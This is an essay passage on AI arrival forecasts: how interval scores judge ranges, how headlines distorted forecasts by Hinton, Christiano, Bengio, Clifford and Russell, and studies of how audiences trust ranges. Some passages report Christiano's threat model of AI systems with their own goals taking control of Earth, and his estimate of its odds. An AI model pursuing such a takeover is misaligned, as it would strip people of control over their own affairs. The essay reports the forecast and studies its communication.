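A 95% range does not strictly rule out any date, because the forecaster has left a 5% chance that the event falls outside it. Popper discussed this problem with probabilistic forecasts at length and concluded that scientists have to adopt a rule for treating very improbable outcomes as refutations in practice. Such a rule could apply to a miss of a 95% range but not to a miss of a 50% range, which is as likely as a hit.

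### Scoring a range

Statisticians have a way to weigh width against error, once the outcome is known. The *interval score*, which Gneiting and Raftery recommend for forecasts of this kind, charges the forecaster for every year of width and then adds a penalty for a miss. Let *l* and *u* be the first and last years of the range, and let α be the probability left outside it, so that α = 0.2 for an 80% range. Then

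score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (number of years by which the outcome misses the range).

If the outcome falls inside the range, the second term is zero. Lower scores are better. (Gneiting and Raftery write the formula with a minus sign, as a reward, and it ranks forecasts in the same order.)

Suppose two forecasters both claim 80% coverage, one with a range of 2028–2043 and the other with 2026–2030. For both, 2/α is 10, so each year by which the outcome falls outside the range is penalized as much as ten years of width.

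| Superhuman AI arrives in | Score for 2028–2043 | Score for 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15 + 10 × 1 = 25 | 4 |
| 2031 | 15 | 4 + 10 × 1 = 14 |
| 2035 | 15 | 4 + 10 × 5 = 54 |

If the event comes in 2031, the narrow range scores slightly better, even though only the wide range contains that year. The narrow range missed by one year, and its author gave the audience much more information about when to expect the event. If the event comes in 2035, the narrow forecast scores far worse, because its author claimed to be 80% sure and was off by five years. The two forecasts score the same when the event comes 1.1 years after the narrow range ends.

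This penalty gives forecasters no reason to make the range wider or narrower than they believe it should be. Suppose a forecaster moves the end of an 80% range one month later. This always adds one month of penalty for the extra width, but it removes ten months of penalty if the event comes after the range. The change is therefore worth making only if the forecaster thinks the chance of such a late arrival is more than 10%. The same holds at the early end, so the best strategy is to leave a 10% chance on each side, as an honest 80% range should. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the software package scoringrules, says that rules with this property encourage honest predictions and discourage hedging, which here means giving a forecast that differs from one's real belief.

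The score depends on the range's coverage. A miss of one year adds 40 points at 95% coverage, 20 at 90%, 10 at 80% and 4 at 50%. If superhuman AI arrived one year before the start of Bengio's range, his score would be 15 points for the width plus 40 for the miss. The forecast Hinton made in May 2023 cannot be scored because he did not give the probability needed to work out α.

Gneiting and Raftery also tested whether it is enough for a range to contain the outcome as often as stated. They simulated a process in which the uncertainty about the next value depends on the current one, and made 100,000 forecasts with 95% ranges by each of three methods. All three methods' ranges contained the outcome almost exactly 95% of the time. The first method adjusted the range to the true uncertainty at each step, and its average penalty was 9.55. The second used the same fixed range every time, and its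 average penalty was 16.09. The third produced the narrowest ranges on average but still did worse than the first, with a penalty of 10.64, because its ranges shrank to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest.

The fixed range resembles a rolling one in that its author ignores new information. It can be right as often as its author claims and still be a poor guide, because it is too wide when events are predictable and too narrow when they are not. The comparison is rough, because the simulation had 100,000 outcomes and a known process, while nobody knows the process that will produce superhuman AI.

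Hinton's even odds from the Romanes Lecture need a different formula, which Gneiting and Raftery also discuss, because he gave only one date. When half the probability falls on each side of a date, the penalty is half the number of years between that date and the outcome. Counting from 2044, he would be penalized 8.5 points for an arrival in either 2027 or 2061.

Both formulas use the date of the event, so they cannot be applied if superhuman AI never arrives. A forecaster who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it never will also cannot honestly give a last year for an 80% range with equal tails, because more than 10% of the probability lies beyond any year they could name.

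## How a range becomes a date in the news

Most people who know of Hinton's or Bengio's forecasts learned of them from a journalist, often from the headline alone. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar and colleagues (2024) studied more than 35 million Facebook posts with links and found that about 75% of shares came from people who had not clicked the link first.

The argument that ranges protect credibility depends on audiences hearing the whole range. A news report can cut off the far end, remove the hedge, change the event or attribute the forecast to the wrong person. Any of these changes can leave scientists answerable for forecasts they never made.

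### "Smarter than humans in five years"

In October 2023 Scott Pelley of the television programme 60 Minutes asked Hinton whether GPT-4 understood what it was doing, and Hinton said that it did. "And in five years' time?" Pelley asked. Hinton thought "it may well be able to reason better than us", according to the transcript in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). The Daily Mail ran its story under a headline saying that AI "will be smarter than humans in five years", which is preserved in a copy, Wombatech's *Geoffrey Hinton, dubbed the 'Godfather of AI,' warns technology will be smarter*.

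The headline changed "may well" to "will" and better reasoning to greater intelligence. Pelley's question had already set the horizon at five years, the near end of the range Hinton had tweeted in May, so Hinton's answer had no far end for the headline to cut. That December he gave even odds for 5 to 20 years, which leaves a 25% chance for the first five if he split the rest equally between earlier and later. "May well" sounds higher than that, and perhaps he felt more confident on the day, but it is still much less certain than "will".

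Only the Mail's headline turned Hinton's answer into an unhedged forecast that can be proved wrong in October 2028, and the Mail printed the hedged quotation further down. CBS News wrote that Hinton saw "a good chance" that AI "may be able to reason better than people", which keeps the event he described and hedges it twice. DP Tribune kept a hedge but changed the event in *'Godfather of AI,' ex-Google researcher* (2023), writing that AI "could outsmart humans". Hogg (2023) dropped both the hedge and the number in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, writing that Hinton believed AI would "soon" be smarter than humans.

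### Whose three years?

In November 2026, Paul Christiano delivered the Hinton Lectures, three evenings of public lectures that Hinton hosted in Toronto, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026). Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

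Christiano described a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals control what happens on Earth, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one civilian facing the US military. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He saw meaningful risk within six to 12 months, but added that "much of the risk is further out".

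Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, covered the lectures for Forbes Australia under a headline in which they "ring a three-year alarm bell". The headline is accurate, and the article credits the sentence to Christiano. But Hinton's is the only person's name in the headline, which also omits the coin flip. If November 2029 passes without a takeover, that will be weak evidence against Christiano and no evidence against Hinton, but someone who remembers only the headline will probably blame Hinton.

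The Danish newspaper B.T. went much further on 13 November with the headline, in translation, "Nobel Prize-winning professor warns: AI will kill us in three years". *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) does not mention three years in the article itself. It quotes Hinton as saying that he had been telling people AI would become smarter than them, "maybe" within 10 years, and that it was frightening to then hear Christiano say it might happen within 18 months.

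The headline therefore left out the hedge, the event, the speaker and Hinton's own number. Christiano's three years referred to a takeover. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after one, but that is a second uncertain step after the coin flip, and "will kill us" presents both as certain.

Sanganee credits the story to The Telegraph, which had published it the day before. The link to the Telegraph's article includes the words "could kill" and "three years". If the headline was similar, The Telegraph had already attributed Christiano's figure to Hinton, and B.T. then changed "could" to "will".

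On 14 November a Pakistani newspaper, Daily The Patriot, repeated the error in another form. Its article *AI could cause the end of humanity in the next 3 years* (2026) attributes the three-year forecast to Hinton and, a few paragraphs later, to Christiano as well, which makes one man's forecast look like agreement between two. The article ends with a reminder that these are potential risks, not certain events, which is a better hedge than B.T.'s.

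Many journalists covering the same week avoided the problem. Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026) named Hinton among those briefing the leaders and had no forecast in its headline. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) also had an undated headline. Burne's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (2026) kept Hinton's condition, that people might fail to control AI, and gave no year. In Toronto, Nichols's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) left Christiano's three years out of the headline.

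### Two years and a lifetime

In June 2023 Matt Clifford, who was advising the British prime minister on AI, gave an interview to TalkTV. He said that the AI models he expected in two years' time could pose threats able to "kill many humans", though not all. He was thinking of biological weapons and cyberattacks. Asked about machines surpassing people, he said two years was at the "bullish end of the spectrum". Newspapers ran headlines that AI could kill many humans within two years.

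Clifford had forecast a capability, but the headlines made it sound like a forecast of deaths. They also left out his remark that two years was an extreme estimate for the larger danger. He replied on Twitter that the headlines did not reflect his view and that opinions on the subject varied widely.

By June 2025 no AI had killed many people, so anyone who remembered the newspaper report could call him an alarmist. His actual statement was closer to what happened. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

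Stuart Russell had a similar experience with a much longer forecast. In *Human Compatible* he recalls a session at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2015, held under rules that forbade quoting speakers by name. Someone asked when superintelligent AI would arrive. He prefaced his answer with "strictly off the record" and said it would probably come within the lifetime of his children. Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph had published his remarks with pictures of Terminator robots and a headline about "sociopathic" robots that could overrun the human race within a generation.

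A child's lifetime could last another eighty years, the figure Russell uses in the book, while a generation is usually 25 or 30. The Telegraph cut about fifty years off the forecast and changed it from a prediction that the technology would arrive to a prediction that it would take over. Russell cites the misreporting as one reason he usually declines to give a date.

Corrections seldom reach everyone who saw the error. In a headline on 31 May 2023, the BBC reported that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He opened an essay that year on the psychology of AI researchers by writing that he had never said this to anyone in the media, and had told the BBC only that the situation was emotionally challenging for people like him. The headline didn't involve a forecast, but his correction appeared in a long essay on his own website, which presumably had far fewer readers than the BBC.

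### Headlines that keep the far end

Some headline writers choose the later date. In April 2025, Hinton gave a range of 4 to 19 years for the arrival of superintelligent AI, and PPC Land wrote of a "takeover within next two decades" in its headline. The headline omitted the four-year figure, which is more useful to a reader who wants to know how soon to prepare, and replaced the arrival of superintelligence with a seizure of power.

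*AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) is about Bengio, and its headline ended "within 10 years". Bengio had given a range of five to 10 years for major risks, so the headline kept the upper end of the range and narrowed the harm to extinction. It also identified him only as "AI godfather", a nickname he shares with Hinton, so people who read only the headline could easily have attributed the forecast to Hinton.

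A headline can alarm readers without shortening a scientist's time horizon. Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024) put Hinton's 30 years in the headline, along with "could" and "terrifying".

### Studies of uncertainty in science news

Researchers have measured how journalists handle scientific uncertainty, though mostly in findings rather than forecasts. Journalists did better in these studies than in the cases above.

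Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, asked people to rate how certain 2,167 scientific findings sounded. They trained a language model on the ratings and applied it to about 431,000 findings from news stories and scientific abstracts. Journalists tended to describe findings with less certainty than the scientists had. James Painter's *Climate Change in the Media* (2013) is closer to this question because climate scientists publish projections as ranges. He examined about 350 newspaper articles from six countries and found uncertainty in roughly four out of five.

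These studies make it hard to believe that reporters routinely remove every hedge, but neither counted how often "5 to 20 years" became "in five years". An article counts as uncertain if "may" appears anywhere in the text. B.T.'s article about Hinton would count as uncertain, even though its headline expresses no doubt. A study of whole articles can therefore miss what happens in headlines, where most of the distortion occurs.

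*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. When a press release exaggerated the advice to readers, 58% of the news stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not. For claims about cause and effect, the figures were 81% and 18%. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but it suggests that much of it was already in the releases.

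### When the speaker supplies the short figure

The same is true of several warnings about AI. Christiano opened with three years and called it his most important sentence, much as a headline writer would present it. His qualifications came later, and he can hardly have expected them to be repeated as widely. Hinton accepted Pelley's five years in 2023 without mentioning 20. Before the Dublin meeting he repeated Christiano's 18 months and said that the figure frightened him. B.T. was wrong to credit Hinton with three years, but Hinton had lent his authority to someone else's short figure.

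In October 2026 he gave a short estimate of his own for the time left to prepare. Huxiu reported in a headline (translated here) that humanity "may have only one or two years left to prepare". The headline includes the hedge, both ends of the range and the right event, and omits only his conditions about the pace of progress. A range this short fits in a headline in full, but it protects him much less, because many people will feel able to judge it by the end of 2028.

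News coverage can also preserve a stated probability. A week after the lectures, Christiano said on a podcast that the risk of an AI takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reduces his rough comparison to a single figure, but it keeps the event, the horizon and the odds, and identifies him by his position. If no takeover happens in that year, a reader can see that he had thought this by far the more likely outcome.

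### How much protection survives

For each of the five main cases, the table compares when the speaker's own words could first be called wrong with when a casual reader of the headline would first call him wrong.

| Speaker and occasion | Speaker's own words | Headline as readers would take it | What the headline lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 60 Minutes, 2023 | No firm date ("may well") | October 2028 | Hedge, event |
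| Christiano, Hinton Lectures, 2026 | No firm date (a coin flip by November 2029) | November 2029, charged to Hinton | Speaker, odds |
| Hinton, before Dublin, 2026 | No firm date ("maybe" by 2036) | November 2029 | Speaker, hedge, event |
| Clifford, TalkTV, 2023 | Mid-2025, for dangerous capabilities | Mid-2025, for deaths | Event, far end |
| Russell, Davos, 2015 | About 2095 ("probably") | 2040 to 2045 | Far end, event |

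The scientist keeps some protection because his words remain on record, and a fair critic who looks them up will find the hedge or the later date. In most of these cases the critic need only read the article below the headline. But the scientist has very little protection among people who saw only the headline. They were given a single date, often for a worse event than he had named, and they will judge him by that. The premise that audiences hear the whole range therefore holds for careful readers but not for many others.

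These cases don't show how many others there are. They were included because something went wrong, and a search for a phrase such as "three years" misses headlines that don't contain it. Two of the four versions of Hinton's 60 Minutes answer dropped the hedge, and only the Mail's also gave a date, but four easily found stories can't establish a rate. Someone could measure the rate by collecting every report of one dated statement, as Sumner and colleagues did with press releases, and recording whether both ends of the range appeared in the headline.

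## Whether listeners trust ranges more than exact figures

A listener who hears the full range of "5 to 20 years" may still think less of the scientist for not being more exact. The argument that ranges protect credibility assumes that this seldom happens. Psychologists have tested something close to that assumption by showing people an estimate with or without a range and asking how much they trust it. In most of these experiments, the range reduced trust little or not at all, and sometimes it increased trust. Trust fell more when speakers said they were unsure, as Hinton did when he gave his range "without much confidence".

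### Why an exact figure sounds like knowledge

There are good reasons to expect a penalty for width. People who ask for a number want one that is both true and useful, but the safest ranges are the least informative. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, called this a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and studied it by having participants in three studies rank estimates in order of preference. Their model adds two costs:

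L = |t − m| / g + α ln g.

Here *t* is the true value, *m* is the middle of the range and *g* is its width. The first term is the error divided by the width, and the second is a penalty for width, so lower totals are better. α sets how much the listener cares about precision.

If α is 1 and superhuman AI arrives in 2034, a forecast of 2028–2043 gets a penalty of 1.5/15 + ln 15, or about 2.8. A forecast of 2030–2033 gets 2.5/3 + ln 3, or about 1.9, so the listener prefers it even though it ended a year too early. This model adds the same penalty for each doubling of the width, so going from 15 years to 30 is no worse than going from one to two, whereas the interval score adds the same penalty for every extra year.

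Before the event, nobody knows the true value, *t*. Listeners can see how wide the range is but can only guess at the error. Those who assume the expert knows the answer will see no advantage in a wide range.

Precision can also change what people think of the speaker. In 2014 Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer showed volunteers answers to geography questions, supposedly from other people. Participants judged those who answered "2,611 miles" to be more confident than those who answered "2,600 miles", according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. In a second experiment, 163 people played a paid game of guessing prices and chose which members of the audience would advise them in later rounds. They preferred people whose suggestions had been more exact, such as $63 rather than $60. According to the Association for Psychological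 Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, the researchers suggest that readers online take precise numbers as a sign of confidence because they cannot see a shrug or hear a hesitation.

The finding that people trust exact numbers more than rounded ones is limited evidence against saying "5 to 20 years". A rounded number is not a range, and the distance between two cities can be looked up, unlike the year superhuman AI will arrive. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) also report that precision stops influencing people once they have reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty. An exact year for superhuman AI might therefore impress only people who think an expert could know it.

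### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

People who give ranges often sound hesitant too, so a dislike of hesitant speakers can be mistaken for a dislike of ranges. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested the two separately. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports match. The researchers varied whether advisers spoke confidently or began with "I am not sure but", and independently varied whether the advice itself was definite or uncertain.

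Participants rated the unsure advisers lower. They did not lower their ratings when advisers gave a range of outcomes, gave a numerical probability, or said that one result was more likely than another. In two of the studies, participants chose between two advisers, and most leaned towards the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The one exception was the word "probably", which participants disliked hearing from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

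Participants risk nothing by giving a favourable rating, so it also matters whether people follow advice that comes with a range. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested this in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, paying 17,615 participants across 12 studies for accuracy. In most of the studies, participants forecast the scores of coming games, then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only the guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also read that the total had a 75% chance of falling between 30 and 60. Participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the best guess they had been shown.

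Participants chose the adviser's estimate about three percentage points more often when it came with a confidence interval. In the largest study, with 3,842 participants, the share who chose it rose from 30.4% to 33.1%. The difference was in the same direction in 11 of the 12 studies and was statistically significant in seven. The increase is small, but the theory that people distrust ranges predicts a decrease.

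One of the 12 studies was about a serious subject, deaths from COVID-19. In July 2020, 3,622 people forecast the total number of US deaths by 1 August, and could revise their answer after seeing a model's forecast. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the model's forecast, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. The average was 0.48 when the forecast had no interval and 0.52 when it had one.

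The same study shows a disadvantage of ranges that is not visible in the average. People whose own first answer already lay inside the model's interval moved less when they saw it (0.37 instead of 0.43), perhaps because they took it as a sign that their own number was reasonable. People whose answer lay outside the interval moved further (0.56 instead of 0.49). In the sports studies, too, the gain came mostly from participants whose forecasts lay outside the interval.

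If this carries over to AI, "5 to 20 years" should most affect someone who thinks superhuman AI is a century away, because it implies that an expert considers their view unlikely. Someone who expects superhuman AI in 18 years can take the same range as agreement and see no reason to consider an earlier date. A wider range leaves more people comfortable with what they already believed.

### Doubt in numbers and doubt in words

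Admitting uncertainty with figures has a different effect from admitting it with a phrase. The clearest comparison in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is an experiment with 1,122 people. Each read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a minimum and a maximum. A third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be "somewhat higher or lower". Everyone rated the number and the writers of the report on scales from 1 to 7.

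| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The sentence lowered the exact figure's score by a full point. The range's score fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant in this experiment.

When the researchers pooled four experiments, they found that a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual ratings typically differ). The unquantified statement lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 with the range, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.21 with the unquantified statement. A later paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison.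 The unquantified statement again reduced trust in the information more than a range did, but it reduced trust in the source in only one of two studies.

Admitting doubt in words reduces trust more than admitting the same doubt with a range. Van der Bles and her co-authors suggest this is because figures make the admission more precise, so people are less inclined to read it as incompetence. A range also sets limits, while a reader told only that a number "could be higher or lower" has to guess by how much.

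The researchers also ran the test on a real news article about unemployment, which they varied on the BBC's website in October 2019 with the BBC's agreement, and 1,531 readers answered questions about it. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9%, and others added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers noticed the added uncertainty, but their trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist did not measurably change. These readers had chosen to take part and already thought well of statisticians, so a more hostile audience might have reacted differently.

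A range can also lower some listeners' trust in a scientist even if the average rating stays the same. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes earlier studies by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic on official estimates of environmental risks. In one, about a third of participants thought a government that discussed a range seemed less competent, and about 40% did not believe it was telling the truth. A later analysis of several such studies found that between 25% and 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

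### How wide is too wide

Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years is much wider than most of the ranges that people saw in these experiments. Van der Bles and her co-authors tested the effect of width with 877 participants by halving and doubling the range around the unemployment figure. This did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed, and the effects on trust were small and irregular. But even the top of their widest range, 1,342,000 to 1,626,000, was only 21% above the bottom, while the top of Hinton's range is four times the bottom.

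Gaertig and Simmons also varied the width of the range in their last study, in which 1,959 participants estimated quantities such as how many of 100 people preferred politics to sports. Participants chose the adviser's guess 34.8% of the time when it came without a range, 40.6% with a 75% interval and 40.8% with a wider 95% interval. The researchers suspect that people care more about seeing that an adviser has thought about uncertainty than about how much uncertainty there is, as long as the range isn't too wide to be informative.

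Another experiment by van der Bles and her co-authors used a range wide enough to compare with Hinton's. Each of 1,200 people read one of eight versions of a statement that British unemployment had fallen. When the text gave a figure of about 116,000 with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, trust in the number hardly changed. When it said only "between 17,000 and 215,000", trust fell by about half a point out of seven. This suggests that saying "5 to 20 years" without a best guess may reduce trust. But the missing central figure cannot be the whole explanation, because "116,000 (±99,000)" reduced trust by about as much. None of the versions reduced trust in the civil servants behind the statistics.

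Whether people welcome a range seems to depend on whether they think an exact answer exists. In their 2023 conference talk, *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Rude, Fox and Hershfield distinguished uncertainty that more knowledge could remove from uncertainty due to chance. They had 299 people compare an expert who gave a single figure with one who gave a range, in cases about investments, builders' bids and the climate. The more an outcome seemed random rather than knowable, the more people preferred the range, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.43.

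They then compared estimates for a past and a future basketball game between the same two teams. Participants rated people who gave the total score as 203 points or as a range as wide as 140 to 260. For a game already played, participants gave better ratings to narrower answers, since someone who had watched it ought to know the score. For a game later that day, they preferred ranges that were neither very narrow nor very wide.

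This helps to explain why the experiments disagree. A range for a distance in miles or the number of unemployed suggests that somebody has not done the work, because someone can look up the distance and officials are supposed to know the number. A range for tomorrow's score doesn't suggest this, because nobody can look the score up yet. Advisers who gave ranges gained standing mostly when they were forecasting, while van der Bles and her co-authors, who studied facts about the past and present, never found a significant gain in trust.

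Listeners could see the arrival date of superhuman AI either as a matter of chance or as something that can be known. The date depends on future discoveries and laws, which should make listeners tolerant of a range. But some people may believe that the companies building AI know roughly when they will succeed, and to them Altman's March 2028 will sound better informed than "5 to 20 years". Even people who regard the date as a matter of chance may find a fifteen-year range too wide, as Rude and colleagues' participants did with the broadest forecasts of a coming game. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, an October 2025 review, likewise concludes that people may receive narrow ranges better than wide ones.

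### When scientists admit that the limits may not hold

Forecasts of sea level resemble warnings about AI more than basketball scores do, because they concern a distant danger and scientists make them in public. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) showed forecasts to a nationally representative sample of Americans. A control group read only the most likely rise. Others also read either a worst case or both a best and a worst case, such as "as little as 1 foot, or as much as 4 feet".

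Giving both ends of a range increased people's trust in the scientists and their acceptance of the message, but giving only the worst case did not. A scientist who says "5 to 20 years" may therefore earn some trust for candour, but probably not from readers who see only "as little as five years".

Some participants also read an admission that storm surges could do damage that nobody can predict. Howe's *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* explains that this admission undermined the benefit of giving a best and a worst case. Stanford News (2019) reports more cautiously that the gains "may be nullified". The effects were modest in any case. In one comparison with people who saw only the most likely figure, the difference was about five percentage points.

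Hinton made a similar admission in May 2023, when he would not rule out a year or two, or 100 years. This was honest, but it removed the limits that seem to make a range reassuring, whereas Bengio's 95% confidence largely keeps them.

The comparison is imperfect because the storms in Howe and colleagues' text added a new source of damage to the forecast, while Hinton was only saying that his dates might be wrong. Listeners would plausibly react to both in the same way, but that is a guess rather than a finding.

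### Where in the range people put the date

Two people can trust the same range equally and still disagree about which values in it are most likely. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) asked people about this in the three studies in *At Home on the Range?* and found large differences in their answers. Some readers of forecasts treat every value as equally likely, while others assume a distribution roughly like a bell curve, with its peak in the middle. In *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts*, people mostly read temperature ranges the second way.

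If a speaker says "5 to 20 years" without explaining how likely each part of the range is, listeners have to choose among these readings, which lead to quite different expectations about the next decade. Assuming the event does fall inside the range, someone who treats all fifteen years as equally likely gives a 33% chance to the first five. Someone who imagines a bell curve centred on 12.5 years, with 95% of it inside the range, gives those five years about 24%, and someone who imagines the lognormal curve centred on 10 years gives them 50%.

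*Seeing What You Want to See* reports two studies in which readers' worldviews affected how they interpreted an ambiguous range, even after the researchers controlled for skill with numbers and general reasoning ability. A person who dislikes regulation could therefore hear "20 years" in Hinton's forecast where a worried parent hears "5", and neither would be misquoting him. The effect weakened when the researchers told readers how to interpret the range correctly.

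Some readers also trust the more alarming end of a range most. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization* cites research in which people took the upper limit of a risk estimate to be its most reliable value. When the estimate is of the time left, the alarming end is the lower number, so these readers would take "5 to 20 years" to mean something close to 5.

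Stating the coverage helps, but it can also confuse people. Løhre and Teigen (2017) ran five experiments on how people connect confidence with width, reported in *Probabilities Associated with Precise and Vague Forecasts* (by "vague" they mean wide). Some participants reasoned, correctly, that a wide range covers more outcomes and so deserves a higher probability. Others associated a wide range with doubt and expected a confident forecaster to give a narrow one. The correct reasoning was somewhat more common among people who saw wide and narrow ranges side by side, and the association with doubt was slightly more common among those who saw only one.

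News readers usually see only one range. Bengio's fifteen-year range with 95% confidence makes sense to someone who knows that high confidence requires a wide range, but others may see a contradiction. They could decide that he is not really confident, or that he is confident of a narrower range.

### "5 to 20 years, but without much confidence"

Hinton's tweet combines a numerical range with a statement about his own confidence, and participants in the experiments judged these two ways of expressing uncertainty oppositely. The range should have done little harm to his credibility, though it was wide and had no central figure. "Without much confidence" is closer to "I am not sure but", the opening that made participants think less of an adviser. His remark that he might be totally wrong would probably have a similar effect.

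Hinton's phrase "without much confidence" could mean that nobody can know when superhuman AI will arrive, or only that he doesn't. If nobody can know, low confidence is what an expert ought to have. But a listener may conclude that Hinton doesn't know and that someone better informed might. People seem to react to whether a speaker refers to himself even when the statements being compared express complete certainty, as the title of *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) sums up.

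Hinton's December 2023 version, which put even odds on a range of 5 to 20 years, should have suited listeners better because it expresses his doubt as a number, and Gaertig and Simmons found in 2018 that people did not penalize numerical probabilities. Bengio's forecast expressed its doubt as a number from the start.

For some audiences the hedge may even have helped. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think things over regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference between these people and others disappeared when the situation was very certain, but the future of AI is uncertain. Such people may well be more common among readers of long interviews with scientists than among the general public. But "without much confidence" suggests low rather than moderate confidence,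 so even they might have preferred a firmer statement.

The size of any of these effects for Hinton is hard to guess, because he is famous. Participants in the experiments knew almost nothing about their advisers, who were statistical models, unnamed officials or strangers. When people have no other evidence of expertise, they have to rely on how sure someone sounds. Hinton has a Nobel Prize, and many listeners had made up their minds about him before they heard any number. His reputation probably suffers less from a hedge, and gains less from a well-judged range, than a stranger's would.

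Most of the forecasts in these experiments were also about events only hours or weeks away, and the paid participants could win a few dollars at most. Gaertig and Simmons warn that people may tolerate uncertainty less in medical decisions, where they may want a clear recommendation as well as a forecast. A warning that AI could escape human control is more like a diagnosis than a forecast of a basketball score. Sea-level rise does have a long horizon and high stakes, and a range with both ends raised trust in that case, but the American participants had already been hearing about global warming for decades.

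Participants also judged their advisers within minutes of meeting them, whereas the public has heard Hinton give "5 to 20 years" in both 2023 and 2025. Anyone who remembers both statements may object more to the range staying the same than to its width.

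## What a missed forecast costs the forecaster

People who argue that ranges protect a scientist's credibility assume that audiences punish a forecaster whose date passes without the event. But audiences may punish a missed range just as hard, even if it sounded honest when the scientist gave it. In that case, a range protects the forecaster only by making a miss less likely. Nobody can test this yet on the 5-to-20-year ranges given in 2023, because they do not begin until 2028. Hinton, however, missed an earlier forecast, and his critics still bring it up.

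### The radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better", and then allowed that "it might be 10 years", according to an essay by a trainee radiologist in The New Republic in October 2024. (Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers.)

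The full forecast already gave a range, from 2021 to 2026. Its two parts are hard to reconcile, because if deep learning might need 10 years, success within five was not completely obvious.

Both years have come, and radiologists are in short supply. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, and 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic had about 260 radiologists in 2016 and now has more than 400, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Its radiology department also uses more than 250 AI models. Wu (2026) explains in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that such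 systems can detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans up the queue, and that some write a preliminary interpretation.

In a June 2026 podcast interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, Hinton gave two reasons for his error. The first was that demand for health care is elastic, meaning that people buy much more of it when it gets cheaper. If AI cuts the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 20% and hospitals order 25% more scans, the total hours stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). If hospitals order more than that, they need more radiologists. The second reason was that he had modelled the profession on one former student, who didn't much like people and had taken a job that only involved reading scans. Most radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients.

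He still expects AI to do nearly all the reading eventually, but "in a much slower time scale than I predicted". Even a flawless program would not have eliminated the profession by now, because Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out.

Hinton had therefore combined a forecast of what AI could do with a forecast of what hospitals would do with it. AI gained the abilities he predicted, but more slowly than he expected, and hospitals did the opposite of what he predicted. "5 to 20 years" is a forecast of what AI could do. Elastic demand and insurance rules would not stop AI from becoming more intelligent than people, though they could matter a great deal to a forecast of what happens afterwards.

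### What critics kept of the forecast

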